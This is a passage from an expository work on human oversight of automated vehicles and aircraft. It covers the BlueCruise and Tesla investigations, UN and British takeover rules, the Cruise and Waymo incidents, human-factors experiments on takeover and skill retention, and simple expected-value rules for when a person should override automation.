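The NTSB named the drivers' overreliance on automation as a contributing factor and criticised both Ford's design and the lack of federal rules. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures. BlueCruise may have worked as designed, but the design relied on an attentive driver and could not reliably detect inattention. The NTSB asked for better monitoring and for stronger rules on reporting crash data, because no federal rule requires these systems to record data in a crash.

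### Can the car detect that it cannot see?

A driver who is allowed to look away depends on the car to detect its own limits. This is harder for a system trained to interpret camera images than for a railway track circuit. A broken wire in a track circuit produces a definite indication, whereas a camera facing a low sun still produces a complete picture. If the software finds no car in that picture, the road may be empty or glare may be hiding one. If the software was trained on few such images, it may also assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

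The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining this problem in Teslas. Digital Trends reports that the agency began an evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla's "degradation detection" detects when glare or airborne matter such as dust has reduced visibility, and whether it warns the driver properly. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA said the data raised concerns about both the original system and a later update, but it has not yet concluded that the cars are defective.

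More sensitive detection would produce more false warnings. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the poor minutes but wrongly warns in 1 per cent of the others. It will give 95 correct warnings and 99 false ones, and miss five poor minutes. If about half the warnings are false, drivers may start to ignore them. If the car stops itself instead of warning the driver, it will make about as many unnecessary stops as necessary ones.

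Comparing several cameras helps when one is dirty, but the same fog or glare can affect them all. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, is a more independent check. Developers can also have the software measure how far ahead it can detect lane markings and limit the car's speed accordingly. A learned system can therefore detect some kinds of degradation, especially those its developers anticipated and tested. It is much harder to show that it will detect a kind nobody thought of, so it should not be the only safeguard.

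A Tesla's driver is meant to back up the automation, and the car uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Tesla's manual says this monitoring does not work in poor lighting, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Darkness could therefore weaken the car's view of the road and its check on the driver at the same time.

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was on, so the crash cannot yet be used to judge the car's road cameras or driver monitoring.

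### Takeover requests in UN rules and British law

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it must issue a takeover request, called a transition demand, and keep driving while the driver prepares to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The car may start the manoeuvre at once if it has a severe fault.

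At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Its automation must be able to handle anything that happens on that stretch, even though it has already detected that it will soon be unable to continue driving.

The UN regulation sets conditions for approving vehicles and leaves it to national law to decide who is liable or can be prosecuted. Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that the driver supervises and keeps the driver responsible throughout. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, scheduled for adoption in June 2026.

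Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. A car can qualify only if it drives safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to intervene. While the car is driving itself, the person who could take the controls, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

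This protection continues after a takeover request until the user takes control or the transition period ends. When it ends, the user has a driver's legal responsibilities again, even if he has not touched the wheel. The car must have given him enough time to take over, and it must still be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

The British rule is fair to someone who is awake and ignores a clear request. It is harder to justify for someone who has fallen ill, because he becomes responsible for the car but cannot control it, and safety then depends entirely on the car's own manoeuvre. The Act sensibly does not require the user to detect faults that the car has missed. In a simulator study that Merat and Louw describe, drivers who had been doing another task took longer to regain control when the automation failed without warning, and left their lane more often.

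The Act became law in May 2024, but its authorisation scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until a car has been authorised, the person at the wheel is legally its driver, even when the automation is driving.

### Why remote help needs an automatic stop

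Remote staff can give the car information or advice while it continues to do the driving (remote assistance), or they can steer, brake and accelerate the car themselves (remote driving). Brettin and colleagues examine what happens in either case if the connection fails.

In one hypothetical case, a driverless car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it through. Halfway along, the connection drops. The only backup is now the car's own system, which was not designed for construction sites, and nobody can predict whether it will stop the car safely.

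Simply braking in a straight line is not a good fallback. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that when a remotely driven car braked, there was a high probability that the car behind would hit it, even if it braked no harder than a person would. Brettin and colleagues also say that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre.

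One proposal would allow remote operation only where the car can still stop safely without the connection, preferably using a separate system built for that purpose. For example, the automated driving system might handle a dry motorway but not rain, while the separate system can stop the car safely in rain but not in snow. A remote operator may then drive the car in rain. The car should not drive in snow, even with a good mobile signal, because it could not stop safely if the connection failed.

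This seems a fair limit on the common claim that remote staff can deal with whatever the automation cannot, since no operator can guarantee a mobile network. The main difficulty is that a system must understand a good deal about construction sites to stop safely in a crowded one. Brettin and colleagues admit that such a system would itself be highly automated, though with a narrower task. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on the road. They accept that someone might reasonably drive a car beyond these limits to rescue people in a disaster.

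German law requires an autonomous car to put itself in a state of minimal risk when it reaches its limits. Brettin and colleagues find it unclear how this fits with calling an operator and carrying on. Germany's 2025 rules for remotely driven cars also require a minimal risk manoeuvre, but do not specify in detail how it must work.

Even with a good connection, the advice may be wrong, and a car that needs advice probably can't recognise every wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, notes that all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

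### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

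Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car pulled over. After a collision, the software made a car either pull out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on factors such as what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it made the car pull over.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. It lost track of the pedestrian afterwards. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop.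 The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where there was little to gain by pulling over.

Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors, but the software misinterpreted their data. The car then carried out a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. The automatic closing of the condenser valves at Fukushima had a similar weakness.

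When a driverless car's software cannot identify what the car has hit, it is usually better for the car to stay put, because moving may kill someone, while stopping may only block a lane for a while. Exceptions include a car stopped on a level crossing or one that is on fire. The Cruise car had already stopped, so there was time for a person to check the camera pictures before it moved again. That person would probably have seen the pedestrian's legs in the left-hand camera's view. Such checks would add little to the work of remote staff because serious collisions are rare.

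Cruise estimated that its software might cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. In February 2026 Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week. A fleet with that mileage and Cruise's fault would have such a collision every two and a half to 25 weeks. Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car where it was.

Cruise says that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because the company had not told officials at a meeting the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the woman. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash using the outside investigations, writes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

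### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller.

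In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic lights were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests to remote staff began to far exceed the usual number. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions until they did. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking or recalling its cars.

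Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, an average of nearly two per car. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

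Its account of the consequences is more useful. People had to retrieve cars on at least 63 occasions. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The standard definition of a minimal risk condition concerns the risk of a crash, so a stationary car can meet it even if it delays an ambulance.

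City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, said state law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

### How the queue forms

To keep up with requests for help, the number of remote staff available must at least equal the number of requests arriving each minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. The figures in this table are invented because no company would tell Markey's office how often its cars need help.

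| Situation | Requests a minute | Minutes per request | Staff needed | Staff available | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 8 | 1 | 8 | 20 | None |
| Power cut | 30 | 1 | 30 | 20 | Grows by 10 a minute |
| Power cut, with harder questions | 30 | 1.5 | 45 | 20 | Grows by about 17 a minute |
| Power cut, with fewer requests per car | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | None |

In the simple power cut, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour. Twenty staff clear 20 requests a minute, so the last car in the queue waits another 15 minutes. If demand then falls back to eight requests a minute, the staff need 25 minutes to clear the backlog.

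Real queues are more complicated. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but it also blocks the cars behind it, which may then need help themselves. Staff also take longer to assess a crowded junction than an empty one. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request goes to a different person as a separate problem.

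Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If all 7,000 crossings of dark traffic lights had taken place between noon and 5:55 pm, and every one had required a confirmation, staff would have received about 20 requests a minute. If Waymo had the same number of staff on duty in December, they could have handled that rate as long as each request took less than three and a half minutes. The average rate of these requests therefore doesn't obviously explain the backlog. The requests may have come in a burst, taken unusually long or included many about gridlock, and the same staff were also serving other cities.

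Extra staff would not have helped much if they lacked the power to act. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that ordinary remote assistants only advise and that only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped car.

### Fewer questions or more staff

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That is mostly right, since the cars could cross dark junctions and usually did. But the software also contributed, because it let each car request help regardless of how many others were doing so. Waymo's staffing worked while requests were largely independent, but a power cut led hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason, much as one flight plan stopped both of NATS's computers.

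Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. In the invented example, if an alert led Waymo to stop sending cars into the area after five minutes, about 50 would be waiting instead of 300.

Having the cars request confirmation less often is cheaper than employing more staff. Removing most of the checks would lose little safety if staff nearly always told the car to go, but if they regularly held cars back from dangerous crossings, the cars would now be making those crossings unaided. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings does not show which is the case, because the company has not published how many involved a confirmation or how often staff refused one.

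Mahmood wants Waymo to be able to call in many more staff in an emergency. Some reserve is necessary, since the next emergency may involve a situation that Waymo has not prepared its cars for. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, and then the cars would have to clear junctions and find somewhere harmless to stop without help, however many remote staff Waymo had. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

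## Experiments on people taking over from automation

Waymo's remote advisers and the drivers who supervise BlueCruise are meant to step in when the automation reaches its limit. Accident reports record when people in such roles failed, but seldom when they succeeded. Experimenters can present the same automation failure to many people, vary how much the automation was doing beforehand, and compare the results. They have mostly used students and simplified tasks, though, and researchers still disagree about how far the results apply to a cockpit or control room.

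### Being out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether people who have been relying on automation are slower to take over, as Bainbridge had argued. Students made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends a choice or makes it. The researchers varied how much of the decision the program took over, then made the program fail. Students who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Students stayed more aware, and recovered better, when the program had left part of the decision to them.

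Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone who works out a route has compared the alternatives, while someone who accepts a recommended route may not know what they were. The experiment is limited because navigation was the participants' only task and because slower decisions are not necessarily worse.

More automation improves performance while it works and makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the one by Endsley and Kiris.

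Because the experiments measured such different things, the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the result always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
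|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, while the other three results met it. However, the rankings don't show the size of the differences, so they can't be used to predict how many seconds a crew will lose.

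The meta-analysis also suggested that the harm is greatest when the automation chooses the action as well as analysing information. In experiments that compared the two kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This finding is the most useful one for designers, who can use it to decide which part of the work to leave with people. However, the individual results show that the correlation comes from only two experiments, both with students and both from the same research group, so the idea is plausible but has little support.

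### Do the results apply to skilled operators?

Jamieson and Skraaning based their objection on the four experiments that used anyone other than students. Those four are weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, because only one has an entry for manual performance after a breakdown. That experiment tested air traffic controllers on a medium-fidelity simulator and found no effect of the degree of automation on any outcome. Another tested airline pilots on a full-scope simulator. The meta-analysis cites it as a case in which more automation helped in routine conditions and hurt when the automation failed, but its pooled figure for breakdowns does not include the experiment.

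Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on a full-scope nuclear simulator. The operators carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. There were eight crews in each condition. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than the others and scored better on the study's measure of awareness.

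Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms:

- The valve failed, but the computerised procedures went on working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, and not whether they knew the current values.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault.
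- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The first criticism seems the most serious. A crew with a working procedure system may well cope better with a stuck valve, but the controllers at Urda had lost the protection system itself. The criticism about numbers also matters. If crews mishandle a fault one time in four when working by hand and one time in two with heavy automation, eight crews would on average fail twice by hand and four times with automation. A difference that small could easily arise by chance.

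Neither side has shown what happens when automation fails in a complex plant with an experienced crew, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. For now, designers have reason to guard against the effect but cannot reliably calculate its size.

### Which skills fade

An experiment that lasts a few hours cannot show what happens to a pilot's skills over years. Direct evidence of skill loss is scarce because researchers would have to follow two groups for a long time and persuade one of them not to use the automation (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*). Most of the evidence is therefore correlational.

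In a 1958 laboratory experiment described by de Winter and colleagues, people learned to keep a model aircraft level and pointing straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. When they tried again one to two years later, they did worse for the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of their training. Other experiments suggest that people generally retain this kind of tracking skill well and forget the steps of a procedure more readily.

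Casner, Geven and colleagues found a similar division among professionals in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route, and recognising instrument failures.

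Pilots who reported more wandering thoughts while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks, but this correlation does not establish that wandering attention was the cause. The experiment also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation for years, so it shows which skills were weak but cannot prove that automation weakened them.

The distinction still matters for training. A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day but leaves the map and flight director on is mostly practising hand-flying, the skill that lasts. Practising without the map, or with an instrument that has failed without warning, would exercise the skills that Casner and colleagues found weaker. It would also be closer to what the crew of Air France 447 needed, since their hardest task was working out what the aircraft was doing.

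### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Research on cars has concentrated on how quickly drivers resume control. A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019), cited by De Winter and colleagues, covered 129 experiments on takeover time. This is usually the time from the car's request to the driver's first action, such as braking or turning the wheel.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or looking at another task, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. They were also quicker if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. A driver on the road may go months without one, so takeover times from repeated trials probably make people look better prepared than they are.

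The larger problem is that takeover time is measured before anyone can tell whether the driver did the right thing, so a fast but dangerous response can score better than a slower, safe one. Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h when it asks the driver to take over, 200 metres from a stationary lorry. One driver grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerves into the next lane without noticing a motorcycle there. Another spends three seconds looking at the road and the mirror, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. This driver covers about 92 metres before braking and 67 while braking, and stops about 40 metres short of the lorry.

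Drivers who do other things while the automation is on can put their hands back on the wheel well before they understand the traffic. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving experiments, found that these drivers knew less about the road situation than people driving manually. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites work on vibrating car seats that found a trade-off between reacting quickly and steering steadily.

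Automation does not always have this effect. De Winter and colleagues report experiments in which it improved drivers' awareness, probably because drivers motivated to watch the road had more attention to spare. An experiment that tests judgement should therefore record where drivers looked before acting, which action they chose and how much room they left, as well as how long they took.

### When can an expert trust a first impression?

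Operators who have no time to analyse a failure have to rely on intuition or a drilled response. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues reliably indicate what is going on. The person must also have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. People can feel sure of an intuition even when these conditions are not met, so their confidence is not good evidence that it is right.

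Controlling an aircraft by hand meets both conditions. Pilots move the stick, see the nose respond and correct it thousands of times. This may help explain why the pilots in the 747 simulator had kept that skill.

Rare failures often come with regular cues, but people usually get too little practice in acting on them. At Urda the number on the driver's display was a regular cue, but the controllers' many routine restarts may have given them little practice in responding to it. Suppose a controller authorises 100 restarts a year, and a train is standing ahead in one case out of 500. If he always orders normal speed, he will be right 499 times out of 500 and wrong about once in five years. Even then, he may not learn of his mistake, because the train ahead may move off in time. His confidence will grow because the exception is rare, whether or not he can recognise it.

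Cues are sometimes misleading. At Three Mile Island, the rising water level suggested that there was too much coolant, and on Air France 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. More years of ordinary operation would not have taught either crew how to read those signs.

Experience can still help in an emergency, since an expert may recognise part of an unfamiliar failure from everyday work. But the driver of Iryo 6011, who had his order corrected, was relying on his memory of a written rule and had time to discuss it. When a system can wait in its safe state, a slow check against the rules is a better basis for a decision than a first impression. If the system cannot wait, people need a drilled response, and instructors have to create the practice and feedback that normal work does not provide.

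### Training with failures

Simulated failures can supply that practice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, with 24 participants who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but the training did not always prevent the serious error of following a wrong diagnosis. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training, so their participants were less prepared for the first failure than a well-trained crew would be.

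Professionals' responses to a failure seem to depend heavily on how instructors present it. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that their regular training already covered. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

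The pilots had evidently learned the responses but had less practice in recognising when to use them. An airline's crews could therefore get perfect simulator results and still hesitate on a real flight. The experiment compared ways of presenting an emergency. It identified a weakness in the training but did not test a new course to fix it. The obvious change is to vary the timing and symptoms, and sometimes include a false alarm, so that pilots have to decide which emergency, if any, they are facing.

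The evidence on manual practice is less direct. The 1958 tracking experiment suggests that people returning to a task after a long break perform worst in the first 15 minutes, and most flight emergencies allow less time than that. This is a reason to practise regularly. But the pilots in the 2014 study controlled the aircraft fairly well with little regular practice, so extra hours of simple hand flying may help less than the same time spent practising navigation and fault diagnosis.

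### Better displays

A display might help people take over by keeping them aware of what the automation is doing. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the harm from breakdowns. It does not conclude that displays are no help, because it included too few experiments to detect a moderate benefit.

Wang and colleagues tested a display that showed hazards instead of the automation's own state. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored a simulated driverless car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. The participants used screens, a vest that vibrated in the direction of each hazard, or both. For the drone, they rated their awareness at 16.0 on average with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without screens. The gains for the car were smaller.

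The result is encouraging, but nobody had to take control. Participants could take as long as they liked before describing what they had noticed, and Wang and colleagues then assessed their awareness by questionnaire. They cite a comparison which found that ratings on this questionnaire were more closely linked to confidence than to accurate knowledge. They also report no increase in workload, but by their own calculation the experiment had less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

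In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that automation should consult the operator before it reaches its limit. In their air traffic example, the software's best plan for separating two aircraft would take one of them too close to the next sector. The software cannot negotiate with that sector's controller, so it asks its own controller to choose between plans, early enough to get an answer before the aircraft must turn. A choice between plans suits a controller who has been planning traffic rather than steering each aircraft.

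The proposal would avoid a sudden handover and leave the choice of action with a person. It depends on the automation detecting its own limit in time, and NHTSA is investigating a weakness in this kind of detection in Tesla's cameras. Nylin and colleagues worked through the proposal using a scripted scenario because automation of this kind did not yet exist. The scenario shows how the exchange could fit into the available time but does not measure whether controllers would make better decisions.

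### Shared and traded control

Another way to keep people in the loop is to have them work alongside the automation continuously. De Winter and colleagues distinguish traded control, in which a person and a computer do the same task at different times, from shared control, in which they do it together. In one form of shared control, the driver and the computer both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the computer is steering and can push against it.

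*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator. The participants were 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36, all from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. In every automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into the rider's path without warning, so the driver had to correct the steering to avoid a collision.

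Under traded control, the automation gave up the steering when the driver pushed the wheel with more than a small force. It began to take the steering back after the driver had eased off for a second. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both steered throughout. Each driver did four runs with each type of control.

Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner under shared control, a large difference, and used less force on the wheel. But the smallest time to collision, meaning how close in time the car came to hitting the motorcyclist, improved by only 0.35 standard deviations. Safety improved much less than reaction time, which is another reason not to judge a takeover by how quickly the driver reacts.

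Even the difference in speed needs some caution, because the researchers measured slightly different responses in the two conditions. They timed both from when the automation began to steer towards the motorcyclist. Under shared control they stopped timing when the driver's force first opposed the automation's, and under traded control when the driver took over the steering. The traded version also gave no warning sounds or takeover requests, and adding them might have narrowed the gap.

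The drivers also had an unusually good chance to prepare. The researchers had told them that the system might make mistakes leading to a collision, and it made eight such mistakes in about a quarter of an hour. The drivers could not brake or change speed. The experiment therefore shows how people use steering alone to correct failures they expect. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring control and do not generalise from them to other drivers.

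Unexpectedly, drivers who reacted later tended to report feeling more in control of the car. George and colleagues suggest that an early reaction needs only a small correction, which may feel like less of an achievement than a large, late one. Whatever the reason, a manufacturer that judged its system by how much control drivers said they felt could favour a design in which they respond too late.

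De Winter and colleagues argued both sides of the question and recommended traded control for simple environments and shared control for moderately complex ones. They reached this position by reasoning, having found only a few experiments that compared the two directly. Traded control makes sense on a quiet motorway, where constant small corrections would give the driver work for little benefit. On a busier road, shared control has the advantage that the driver is already steering and does not have to be called back. The Delft experiment supports that advantage for one manoeuvre, but its drivers were not professionals and spent only minutes with each system. A closer test would have people use shared control for weeks before a single unexpected failure, since they may by then have learned to let the wheel guide their hands.

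## Calculating who should have the last word

The driving experiment at Delft measured how people respond when automation steers them towards a collision. To decide whether people should be able to override automation, designers also need to know how often it is wrong and how much loss each kind of mistake causes. Expected-value analysis multiplies the loss from each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The answer can favour the person or the machine, and the failure that makes a machine less reliable may also make the person less reliable.

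### Comparing a person with a machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) provides a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. To apply it, the analyst needs to know how likely a failure is, how often the person and the machine would each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and how good or bad the outcomes of right and wrong decisions would be.

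In an invented example, 100 real failures occur in 100,000 checks. The machine misses 5 per cent of the failures and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other checks. The person misses 20 per cent of the failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.5 per cent of the other checks.

| | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 5 | About 2,000 |
| Person | 20 | About 500 |

The machine misses 15 fewer failures and raises about 1,500 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is worse than 100 false alarms. That seems likely on a railway, where a false alarm delays a train and a miss may cause a collision. In an airliner accelerating for take-off, a false alarm is much more serious because it may make the crew brake hard with little runway left. If failures were ten times rarer, a miss would have to be worse than about 1,000 false alarms to justify choosing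 the machine.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One reason to want them is that an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

In practice, a person often checks the machine's alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats the person and the machine as a single detection system in which both see partly the same noisy evidence. Designers usually set the alarm threshold for the best balance of detections and false alarms by the machine alone. In the analysis, this threshold did not give the best overall performance, which depended heavily on how the person responded to the alarms. A sensitive alarm may perform well on its own and still make the pair perform worse if it sounds so often that the person stops checking.

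### A simple override rule

An override involves a different choice, because the automation has already acted and the person must decide whether to cancel its action. The following rule is a simplified illustration. It uses five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the automated action is wrong.
- *h* is the chance that the person overrides it when it is wrong.
- *f* is the chance that the person overrides it when it is right.
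- *Cw* is the loss from a wrong action left standing.
- *Cr* is the loss from a right action cancelled.

Without an override, the expected loss is *q* × *Cw*. With one, it is *q*(1 − *h*)*Cw* + (1 − *q*)*f* × *Cr*, assuming that a justified override always averts the loss. Allowing the override therefore pays when

*q*/(1 − *q*) > (*f*/*h*) × (*Cr*/*Cw*).

If the two losses are equal and the person has *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0625. Allowing the override reduces the expected loss if more than about 6 per cent of the automated actions are wrong. If the person loses some instruments, so that *h* falls to 0.5 and *f* rises to 0.2, the threshold rises to about 29 per cent.

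The difference is large. Suppose the automation intervenes 1,000 times and is wrong in 100 of them:

| | Wrong actions left standing | Right actions cancelled | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Override, instruments working | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Override, some instruments lost | 50 | 180 | 230 |

Letting the person override the automation prevents about a third of the losses when the instruments are working, but more than doubles the losses when some of them are not. The increase comes mostly from the person cancelling correct actions.

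The automation may rely on the same lost instruments. If their failure raised its error rate from 10 to 30 per cent, an override would reduce losses only from 300 to 290. Degraded automation is therefore not enough to justify giving a person authority, because the person's judgement may have degraded as well.

Unequal losses can outweigh every other factor. If cancelling a correct automatic action does 100 times as much harm as allowing a wrong one, as it might with a reactor shutdown, even the person with working instruments should have an override only if the automation is wrong more than 86 per cent of the time. If allowing the wrong action is 100 times as harmful instead, the threshold falls to about one wrong action in 1,600. MCAS is closer to this second case, because the 737 MAX could fly without it.

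*q* refers only to occasions when the automation has acted, so it can be high even when the equipment is reliable. If a real danger and a false activation each occur once in 100,000 flights, about half of all interventions are wrong.

It is optimistic to assume that a justified override always works. If it averts the loss only a quarter of the time, the threshold for the person with working instruments rises from 6 to 20 per cent. An override can fail because it comes too late, and Nylin and colleagues point out that taking over from degraded automation may take longer than doing the task without automation. The person has to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it.

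### Rejected take-offs

Time pressure is central to the work of Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), he describes his analysis of an engine failure during the take-off run. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew know before they start. Below V1 they should stop, and once they have reached it they should continue the take-off. To stop, the pilot must take the first action to slow the aircraft by the time it reaches V1.

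Applying the rule can take judgement, because the pilot may not be sure that an engine has failed. Suppose V1 is 75 metres per second (270 km/h) and the aircraft can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It then needs about 940 metres to stop. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds after V1 while the aircraft accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 1,140 metres from the point where it reached V1, and the runway may not have the extra 200 metres.

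Inagaki concluded that the pilot should have authority over the decision well below V1, and that the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate because he cannot tell whether the engine is faulty. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation. Inagaki calls this a proof, but it holds only under the assumptions of his mathematical model, including those about how accurately the pilot and the computer detect engine failures. The general pattern is convincing, since a pilot's extra judgement is little help if it comes too late.

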